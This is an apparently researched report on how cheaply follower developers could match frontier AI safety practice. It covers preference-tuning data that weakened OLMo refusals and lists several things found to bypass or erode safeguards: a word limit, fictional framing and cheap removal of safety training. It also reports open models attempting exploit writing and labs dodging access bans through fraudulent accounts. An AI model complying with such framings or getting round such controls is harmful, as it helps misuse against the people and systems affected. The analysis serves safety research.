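Anthropic has published the harness, the software that runs the agents and scores their methods, so that others can use it to align their own models. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960. About 160 half-hour training runs add another $160 at $2 per GPU-hour. A follower could search for a fix to one failure in a small model for around $1,100, plus the cost of scoring. The week-long searches on the larger open models needed far more computation, with eight GPUs for each of the twelve agents. At the same prices, each search would cost about $40,000, again without scoring.

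These sums are small for any company that could come close to the frontier. In the invented example from the first section, company A's models refuse 98 of 100 dangerous requests and company B's refuse 70. If B closed 67 percent of its gap, as the agents did for jailbreaks on Phi-4-mini, its model would refuse about 90. That would remove most of A's practice lead on this measure without help from A's staff. This weakens the third premise, because a follower whose cheap post-training leaves safety out can put much of the measurable part back at little cost, if it wants to.

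However, outsiders cannot check the most impressive result, because only Anthropic has the Opus 4.8 checkpoint. The closest experiments they can repeat are on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, where a stronger agent than Sonnet 5 worked for longer and closed 22 and 39 percent of the gap. Each model started from a different level of safety, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 65 percent, but they are a more cautious guide to what a follower might achieve. The follower would also have to rent a frontier model to do the research, or find out whether an open-weight one is good enough.

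Part of the practice lead also lies outside the model. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection. In practice, the company closed that gap with safeguards around the model, which the harness doesn't reproduce. Anthropic can also do better than the released Opus 4.8, since its later Claude Opus 5 scored better on various measures in the company's automated audit.

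Knowing which failures to test for may be the hardest part to copy. The agents need a score to optimize, and nobody can build a benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed. A developer with the most capable models is likely to see new failures first, and can keep its lead in safety practice for as long as others lack the tests. If it publishes the tests, followers can start work on a fix within days.

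Fixing known failures quickly could also make a time lead more useful. A developer that needs 60 hours for this work instead of months can use more of its lead to work on failures it doesn't yet understand. But the researchers warn that progress on these failures may be slower than progress on capability. Some may appear only after days of autonomous work, so each test would take far longer than the half-hour runs that let the agents try so many ideas.

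## How preference training weakened refusals in the OLMo models

A follower who wants a safe model can start from one that already refuses dangerous requests and add skills through preference tuning. In the delta learning experiments, this tuning reduced the student's resistance to jailbreaks, and Geng and colleagues could only conjecture why. The effect is easier to study in the OLMo models because the Allen Institute publishes their training data and a copy of each model after every stage of post-training. Outsiders can find the stage at which a refusal disappeared, edit the data and run that stage again.

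### A word limit that turns a refusal into an answer

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the AI research company Goodfire, compares OLMo 2 7B just before and just after DPO. When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, both versions refused in all 100 attempts each. When the prompt also set a 50-word limit, the earlier version still refused every time, but the version after DPO complied in 95 percent of attempts.

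Xiao and Aranguri found the same pattern in 120 harmful requests with formatting instructions, which they took from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Compliance rose sharply after DPO, but only when the request included the formatting instruction. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

To find the cause, they used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

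1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 on which only the later version complied, and only with a formatting instruction.
2. For each of the 150, they ran both versions' answers through the earlier model and averaged the activations over each answer. Subtracting the refusal's average from the complying answer's gave a direction, and the mean of all 150 directions stood for the change in behaviour.
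3. They did the same subtraction, chosen minus rejected, for each of the 378,000 pairs in the preference data.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is near 1 for a pair that pushes the model towards the new behaviour, near 0 for an unrelated pair and negative for a pair that pushes the other way.

The highest-ranked pairs mostly involved harmful or sexually explicit requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. In these pairs the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs the chosen answer was the refusal, so the dataset both encouraged and discouraged refusing.

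As in the Tülu 3 recipe, a pool of models (twenty in this case) wrote the answers, and GPT-4o's grades determined which one was chosen. A refusal ignores the word limit along with the rest of the request, so a judge that gives credit for following instructions would tend to grade it lower. That would explain why formatting instructions matter so much, though Xiao and Aranguri did not test this directly.

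They then changed the data in three ways and repeated the DPO stage each time:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful compliance | Effect on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No clear loss in maths or instruction following; slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% | Small loss in maths; slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
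| Remove every pair with an answer from four of the twenty models | 84% | No significant loss in maths |

Ranking all the pairs took 12 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $30. Having GPT-5-mini judge them cost $500, and a method based on training gradients cost $320. Both worked better than the $30 method when Xiao and Aranguri removed only a few thousand pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 test requests, which by their description involved sampling and scoring 3.2 million answers.

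The 84 percent figure doesn't show that a few identifiable models were to blame. Xiao and Aranguri tried four ways of picking the worst four models and got a different set each time, and the figure appears to come from the most successful set.

*Where do LLM values come from* points out that some pair will always rank first, so a suspicious-looking pair at the top of the list may not have caused anything. A ranking also can't explain why the pairs that favoured refusal failed to cancel the others out. The retraining avoids the first problem. It kept the student and the method the same and changed about 8 percent of the pairs, and most of the behaviour went away. This is strong evidence that the data caused this one narrow failure.

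### Olmo 3 refuses less after preference tuning

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), looked for a broader change in the next generation. They tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct at five points, from the base model to the finished one, on 43,960 requests. Each request sets two values against each other, out of 265 in total. Refusing to reproduce someone's protected work, for instance, counts as favouring intellectual property rights. A judge model rated how far each answer favoured each value, and the researchers turned the results into a score s for every value, using a formula that also serves to rank chess players:

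P(A wins over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

A value that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 percent of their contests.

Values related to safety, such as age-appropriateness and care for people with trauma, rose during supervised fine-tuning, when the training data included explicit safety examples. They then fell during direct preference optimization (DPO), while values such as luxury and goal orientation rose. Later reinforcement learning changed little.

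The researchers could partly predict the shift from the preference data alone. They averaged the chosen-minus-rejected directions over the dataset and measured how closely the average aligned with a direction for each value. The predicted order of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual order, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using one percent of the data gave much the same prediction, so the cause of the shift seems to be spread through the whole dataset. Removing a few thousand bad pairs may therefore help less with a general drop in refusals than it did with the word-limit failure.

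But Sun, Conmy and Engels found that most of the change was the model refusing less often. Their method probably detected little else, and the longer write-up calls the prediction results "somewhat inconclusive". The study is good evidence of fewer refusals but much weaker evidence that the model's values changed.

In one smaller experiment, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a 16,000-pair sample of Olmo 3's preference data. The model became safer, and its values moved further than they did with the original labels. In another, they tuned the model on harmlessness preferences, in which the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, but the model still became less safe. Even the chosen answers were far less safe than what the model would have written by itself. A supervisor can therefore rank two answers correctly and still make the model less safe, if the model's own answer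 would have been safer than both.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found the drop in refusals in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Meta's Llama family. The largest Llama model was trained on the older Tülu 3 preferences and the other three on Olmo 3's, according to Goodfire's companion article, *Predictive Data Debugging*. Many of the preference pairs responsible presented a harmful request as fiction. In one, the user described an imaginary world without ethics and asked for help finding a drug dealer in it, and the chosen answer went along with the request.

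Some of the lost refusals were no loss. The same models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. A developer might accept a few more harmful answers in exchange, but Bhalla and colleagues found that it doesn't have to accept as many as plain DPO produces. Their most consistent remedy changes the reward instead of the data:

new reward = old reward − λ · (score for the unwanted behaviour)

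The score is computed from the model's activations, and λ sets its weight. With this correction, the models refused more harmful requests and kept most of the skill they had gained from DPO. Getting better at following prompts therefore doesn't have to weaken refusals, at least for ordinary harmful requests. Geng's results had left open whether a student must lose jailbreak resistance as it improves.

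The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) accepts the finding and agrees that the preference pairs were the source. Its own safety scores show the effect less clearly. Ettinger and colleagues report an average over several safety tests. For the 7B model, it barely moved during DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9, then fell to 87.6 in the final model. For the 32B model, it fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during DPO and ended at 89.5. In the 7B average, a gain on one test may have offset a loss on another. Both outside studies measured refusals at 7B more directly.

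### Who wrote Olmo 3's preferences

Olmo 3 uses an adapted delta learning recipe, so it might look like a case of weak supervision. The models that wrote its pairs show otherwise. For the Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues combined three kinds of pairs:

- In the first kind, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, with no judge.
- In the second, several models answered and a GPT model judged. The first attempt at this failed, apparently because all the answers were too good to differ much. The team then made sure that weaker models took part and used the worst answer as the rejected one.
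- The third kind covers longer conversations, where the last reply came from either the same Qwen pair or GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

Before preference tuning, the 7B student scored 65.1 on the MATH problems and 21.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while Qwen3 32B scored 84.3 and 67.9. Qwen also outscored the 32B student on both tests. Only the rejected answers came from a model weaker than the student.

However, Qwen3 32B averages only 81.6 on the institute's safety tests, about 8 points below the 7B student before DPO and more than 10 below the 32B student. The students therefore learned to prefer the answers of a model that was more capable but less safe than they were, much as in the harmlessness experiment.

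About 26,700 of the recipe's 260,000 prompts, or one in ten, came from collections made for safety training. But in the pairs without a judge, the larger model's answer is always marked as the better one, whatever it contains. If Qwen3 32B helps with a harmful request and the 0.6B model refuses, training on that pair favors helping. Ettinger and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### Whether a stronger supervisor would have helped

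OLMo 2 had strong supervision too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that GPT-4o judged the preference pairs, and that the models that wrote the answers ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-4o itself. Some of the answers came from the model being trained. Refusals weakened in both generations, which shows that a strong supervisor does not prevent this. Neither generation tests a weak supervisor.

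Training on human preferences can also weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. DPO on those votes lowered refusals of harmful requests by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The drop was smaller, at 6.8 points, in a version of the model that had seen safety-related text late in pre-training.

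The most direct test of strength comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*. They tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on answers to the same 10,000 safety prompts, and varied only where the answers came from. Then they tried 100 harmful prompts on each model and counted the percentage that produced a fully harmful answer. These are the results for three of the six:

| Source of the preference pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
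|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer from GPT-4o, rejected from the student | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Chosen answer from a larger open model, rejected from the student | 50 | 62 | 68 |
| Best and worst answers from a pool of eleven models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Best and worst of the student's own answers | 16 | 3 | 29 |

In the last two rows, a separate reward model picked the best and worst answers. The students that learned from their own answers were the safest in all six cases. When the researchers used general prompts instead, all the sources produced similar skill scores, so a developer who checked only skills would not have noticed a problem.

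The harm to safety seems to come from always taking the chosen answer from one source and the rejected answer from another, rather than from using strong supervisors. The pool in the third row included GPT-4o and several models with about 70 billion parameters, yet its students did much better than those in the first two rows. Pairs in which human-approved answers were preferred to the student's own did about as badly as the GPT-4o pairs. A simple classifier could tell the chosen and rejected answers apart almost perfectly, so the student could learn a style instead of anything about harm. Curci and colleagues had found the same weakness in tests of skill. Wang and colleagues evened out the length, formatting and relevance of the answers, but none of these changes solved the problem, so what the students picked up on remains unknown.

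The best evidence about weak supervisors is still the delta learning safety table, where the loss of jailbreak resistance varied more among the three weak pairs than between any of them and the data judged by GPT-4o. Together with the label-swapping experiments, this makes it likely that the content of the preference pairs matters more than the strength of whoever supplied them. The evidence doesn't prove this, because the two OLMo generations differ in their base models, prompts and fine-tuning data as well as their preference data, and the delta learning table covers only one small student model.

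These results partly support the third premise, that the recipe carries capability without safety. Preference tuning often does raise skills and lower refusals, but weak supervision is not specifically responsible. A frontier developer that trained on similar pairs with a much better judge would run the same risk. Some users of open-weight models remove refusals deliberately, but none of these teams set out to do so, and a follower who downloads one of these datasets can weaken its own model's refusals without noticing.

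These failures are easy to repair once somebody knows what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri found the word-limit failure by chance while reading chat logs. Goodfire's later method also found a cluster of fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen answers told the story in vivid detail and the rejected ones were polite refusals, and after DPO the model readily wrote such stories. This behavior is harmless, but no developer would have had a test for it.

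## Open-weight models as a starting point for others

Anyone can download the student models used in the experiments above, except those that belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. The second premise, that outsiders can obtain a good enough base model, depends on how close these free models come to the best commercial ones.

The Chinese companies Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen) make the strongest open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that American businesses already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. The committee found no American open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. It attributed much of the Chinese progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

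### Four to eight months behind

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two measurements of narrower skills for the autumn of 2026.

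| Measurement | Open-weight model | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the best | General | 3 months, 7 index points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best | General | 4 months, 8 index points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
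| Epoch AI, September 2026 | The best on this test | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

Other estimates fall in the same range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes the figure in its title from a September 2026 Mozilla report. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, is six months behind, and thinks the gap could not be less than four.

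Epoch AI's months and points seem not to match. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

and not four. The two figures can differ because a lag in months usually runs back to the first closed model that did as well as the open one, while a gap in points runs up to the best closed model of the day. Closed models improve in jumps, so the first one to match an open model may already be well above it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from a different index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

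The gap to the current leader matters more for a safety lead. A developer that is seven months of normal progress ahead could pause for longer than the four-month figure suggests without losing its lead.

### Why the lag is longer in real use

CAISI's detailed results for GLM-5.2 show how much the lag depends on the test. Three of the tests below are public, and PortBench is CAISI's own private test. In PortBench, models must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

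| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The three models are almost level in maths and science, but GLM-5.2 scores little more than half as much as GPT-5.5 on PortBench. Z.ai had rated its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

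One explanation is that questions from public tests end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to such tests. Another is that the maths and science tests have become too easy to separate the best models. Both probably contribute. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, supports the first explanation, putting open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

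The lag also grows with task length. On 70 short security exercises (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*), UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open models have been catching up on this measure.

Comparing scores without considering cost can hide a further difference between models. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot reports all of Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort, a setting at which it typically writes many more tokens than its American rivals do on similar tests. Customers who pay per token may not want to use that setting.

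All these lags are also measured between release dates. A frontier developer can use a new model internally before it goes on sale, while an outsider has to wait until the weights can be downloaded. This makes the outsider's lag longer, by an amount the published figures don't show.

### What a download is worth

Downloading a model spares an outsider the cost of pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train Kimi K2.5. If each GPU performs 400 trillion of them a second, the training took

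5.8 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 4.0 million GPU-hours

or about $8 million at two dollars per GPU-hour. For GPT-5, Epoch AI gives 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate that it labels speculative. The same sum comes to about $92 million. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index in January 2026, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months before. If the estimates are right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 with about a eleventh of the computation, and then gave the result away.

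Moonshot released the finished Kimi K2.5 model, but the European Open Source AI Index found no base-model weights for it. Outsiders therefore have to build on Moonshot's post-training, including its safety training and its faults. This doesn't rule out weak supervision, since most of the experiments in earlier sections also started from fine-tuned or finished models, but a finished model usually has less room to improve.

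Z.ai has shown how much post-training can improve a strong model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 appeared in August, only two months after GLM-5.2. But Z.ai also wrote of "scaling" its post-training, which suggests a large and costly run. Even after that run, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in computer security, according to the October measurement.

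Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. If that is true of Chinese models generally, they trail mainly in pre-training, which a weak supervisor cannot do.

### Who can afford what

The best open models are too large for many outsiders to run or retrain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes, the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Retraining every parameter usually takes around 16 bytes for each, because the training program also stores the latest correction to each parameter and running averages of past corrections. That comes to about 45,000 gigabytes, or some 320 chips. Freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters instead takes little more memory than running it.

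The table combines the prices from earlier sections with these estimates. It includes GPU rental at two dollars an hour and, where agents did the research, the cost of running them. It excludes salaries, data and failed attempts. The GPU numbers for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 assume training lasted three months.

| Follower or leader | Starting model | Hardware | Post-training it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
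| University group | Open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, such as Qwen3 or Olmo 3 | One server with eight GPUs | Preference tuning on two small models' answers, $170 to $250 (2025); transfer of a small model's reinforcement learning gains, $64 (July 2026); agents' search for one safety fix, about $1,100 (August 2026) |
| Start-up | The largest open models, such as Kimi K3 | 24 GPUs to run Kimi K3 or train added parameters; about 320 to retrain it fully | Agents' search for a training method, $18,000 (April 2026); week-long search for safety fixes in a model of 32 or 72 billion parameters, about $40,000 (August 2026); a month of full retraining of Kimi K3, about $460,000 |
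| Large Chinese laboratory | Its own; about $8 million of GPU time for Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | About 1,900 GPUs for Kimi K2.5 | A large new run on an existing base model, as with GLM-5.3 (August 2026); Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million |
| Frontier developer | Its own, which it does not release; about $92 million of GPU time for GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 21,000 GPUs for GPT-5 | Everything above, as well as full production training |

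A university group can repeat nearly all the published experiments, but on models far below the frontier. But those models are improving. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

The start-up gains most from cheap post-training. For a few hundred thousand dollars, it can get a specialised version of a model perhaps six months behind the frontier, when pre-training a comparable model would have cost millions. It would still need good data or tests for its speciality, and no public experiment has shown weak supervision working on a model of this size. A company with serious ambitions may also spend much more, as Cursor reportedly did on Composer 1.5.

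Licences matter to a start-up too. GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 allows anyone to modify the model, but companies that sell access to it may need a separate agreement, and products above certain user or revenue thresholds must display its branding. Purely internal use is exempt.

For a large Chinese laboratory, the supply of chips matters more than the price of post-training, because a better base model needs thousands of GPUs and weak supervision does not provide them. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 454* that American export controls have starved China of the most advanced chips, and reports that Huawei is testing ways to train models with lower-precision arithmetic, which takes less compute.

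These estimates support a limited form of the second premise. Outsiders can obtain a model good enough for the cheap methods to work on, and better ones become available every few months without any effort from them. But downloading an open model doesn't by itself put anyone ahead of the developers who made it, and those developers are still months behind the frontier.

### Safety on the day of release

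A follower that builds on a released model inherits its safety training, so the state of that training at release matters. In April 2026, researchers from Constellation (an AI safety research centre in California), the Anthropic Fellows Program and several universities published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*. In Clark's summary, Kimi K2.5 had similar abilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas with both peaceful and dangerous uses, but it refused significantly fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. It also scored substantially worse than both models on misaligned behaviour, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse in an automated audit.

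Yet the same model refused every request in HarmBench, a well-known public set of harmful prompts. Its perfect score there was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, as was also true of scores on skill benchmarks.

Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes one of the models in the comparison, and some of the researchers were on its fellowship programme. But GPT-5.2 also did better than Kimi K2.5, and CAISI's tests of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, point in the same direction. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten practical tasks in writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

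GLM-5.2 did better against prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. None of 31 published attacks worked. It resisted attacks designed for each model longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American models.

Part of the difference between the countries comes from how CAISI ran the comparison. It tested the American models as customers use them, with any filters the developer had added around the model. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights. This is the relevant comparison for an outsider, because a download doesn't include the developer's filters, but it may make GLM-5.2's safety training look worse relative to the others' than it is.

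Kimi K3 is newer and more capable, and TechInformed reports that its safeguards also did not stop it from attempting to write exploits in a joint British and American test. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at such work, which limits the harm for now.

Clark takes some comfort from Kimi K2.5 having less severe safety problems than DeepSeek V3.2, and suggests that smarter models tend to be at least superficially safe. But anyone with a model's weights can undo its safety training at small cost and keep nearly all its capabilities.

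People disagree about whether free access is worth that risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

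### OpenAI's worst-case test

If outsiders can remove safety training, a developer needs to know what its model could do without it. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained internal copies to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. The copies still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High", the capability level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards.

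OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that, on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what malicious users could already do.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, and OpenAI ran it with training tools that few attackers could match. But the conclusion holds for only one model at one time. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and o3 147.3, and by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 had reached 151.6. Nobody can therefore rely on the 2025 result for the open models of 2026. This doesn't mean Kimi K2.6 would have reached "High", because a general score doesn't measure danger in biology.

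Comparing each new model with other open models can also let the overall danger keep rising, if developers may release models that are slightly more dangerous than the existing ones.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Another reply is to make sure that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

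1. A program searches each document for terms from a list. About 91 percent of the pre-training documents contain too few of them to need a closer look, and stay in.
2. A small language model reads the rest and removes those that contain the unwanted knowledge.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every document the first stage flagged, about 8 percent of the pre-training text. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent of the computation for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which would cost roughly $5,800 to rent at two dollars per GPU per hour.

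The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but it quickly lost its effect even when O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

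That result matters for a follower who is careless but has no bad intentions, because filtering is a safeguard they inherit and are unlikely to lose. Preference tuning can weaken refusals by accident, as it did in the OLMo models, but it could hardly teach a model the biology that was left out of its pre-training.

Filtering has limits, however. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, which worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' scores. The models were small and were tested on factual questions. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

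Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A model can be useful to almost everyone without knowing how to make a virus more infectious, but finding and exploiting software flaws takes largely the same skills as good programming. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on unpatched versions, at about $1,000 each. A developer could not easily filter out that ability and still sell a coding model. Deception and sycophancy are behaviors rather than bodies of knowledge, so a follower who wants an honest model would still have to do the safety training.

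Only the company that pre-trains a model can filter its pre-training data. Most followers start from a model pre-trained by a Chinese laboratory, so they have to accept whatever data the laboratory decided to leave in.

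## The distillation campaigns against American models

The strongest open-weight models come from companies that American developers accuse of copying their models through distillation. This is the reverse of weak supervision, because a stronger model is used to train a weaker one. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from training competing models on their outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese laboratory that wants to distill Claude therefore has to hide its identity.

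### What the laboratories collected

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them, about four fifths, to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

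The laboratories used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and opened new accounts when Anthropic closed old ones. Anthropic identified the companies from the requests' metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

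Claude's answers were useful at several stages of post-training. MiniMax mainly wanted examples of programming and tool use, and Moonshot also wanted data analysis, image understanding and computer use. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gives a student model worked solutions to imitate. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria and so serve as the reward model for reinforcement learning.

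The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger and cover seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
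| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count; bought records of other people's exchanges |

The two columns don't give a rate of growth, because they cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns. Some of the traffic was also not distillation, since Alibaba had Claude help build its training software and study new model designs, as any engineering team might.

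Anthropic says that Moonshot also forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Customers who judged Kimi by that service may have been judging Claude. Running a model from its downloaded weights, as CAISI did when it tested GLM-5.2, avoids this problem.

### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In a White House memorandum of April 2026 known as NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The memorandum commits the government to share information with American developers, work out defences with them and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026), but none of these steps imposes a penalty yet.

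According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios warned that the copies could appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This fairly modest claim fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 did well on public tests but much worse on a private one.

On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies write that these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

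The agencies' lists of teacher models don't always support such a strong claim. The agencies say DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on the outputs of a dozen American models, including GPT-5. But R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so the original R1, whose success started the debate, could not have been trained on GPT-5's outputs. The list may cover later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free.

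The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also said China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the agencies offered no evidence.

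American companies do learn from Chinese models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began its supervised fine-tuning with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American developers also trained their models on text scraped from the internet. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, treats the resulting charge of hypocrisy as one that needs an answer.

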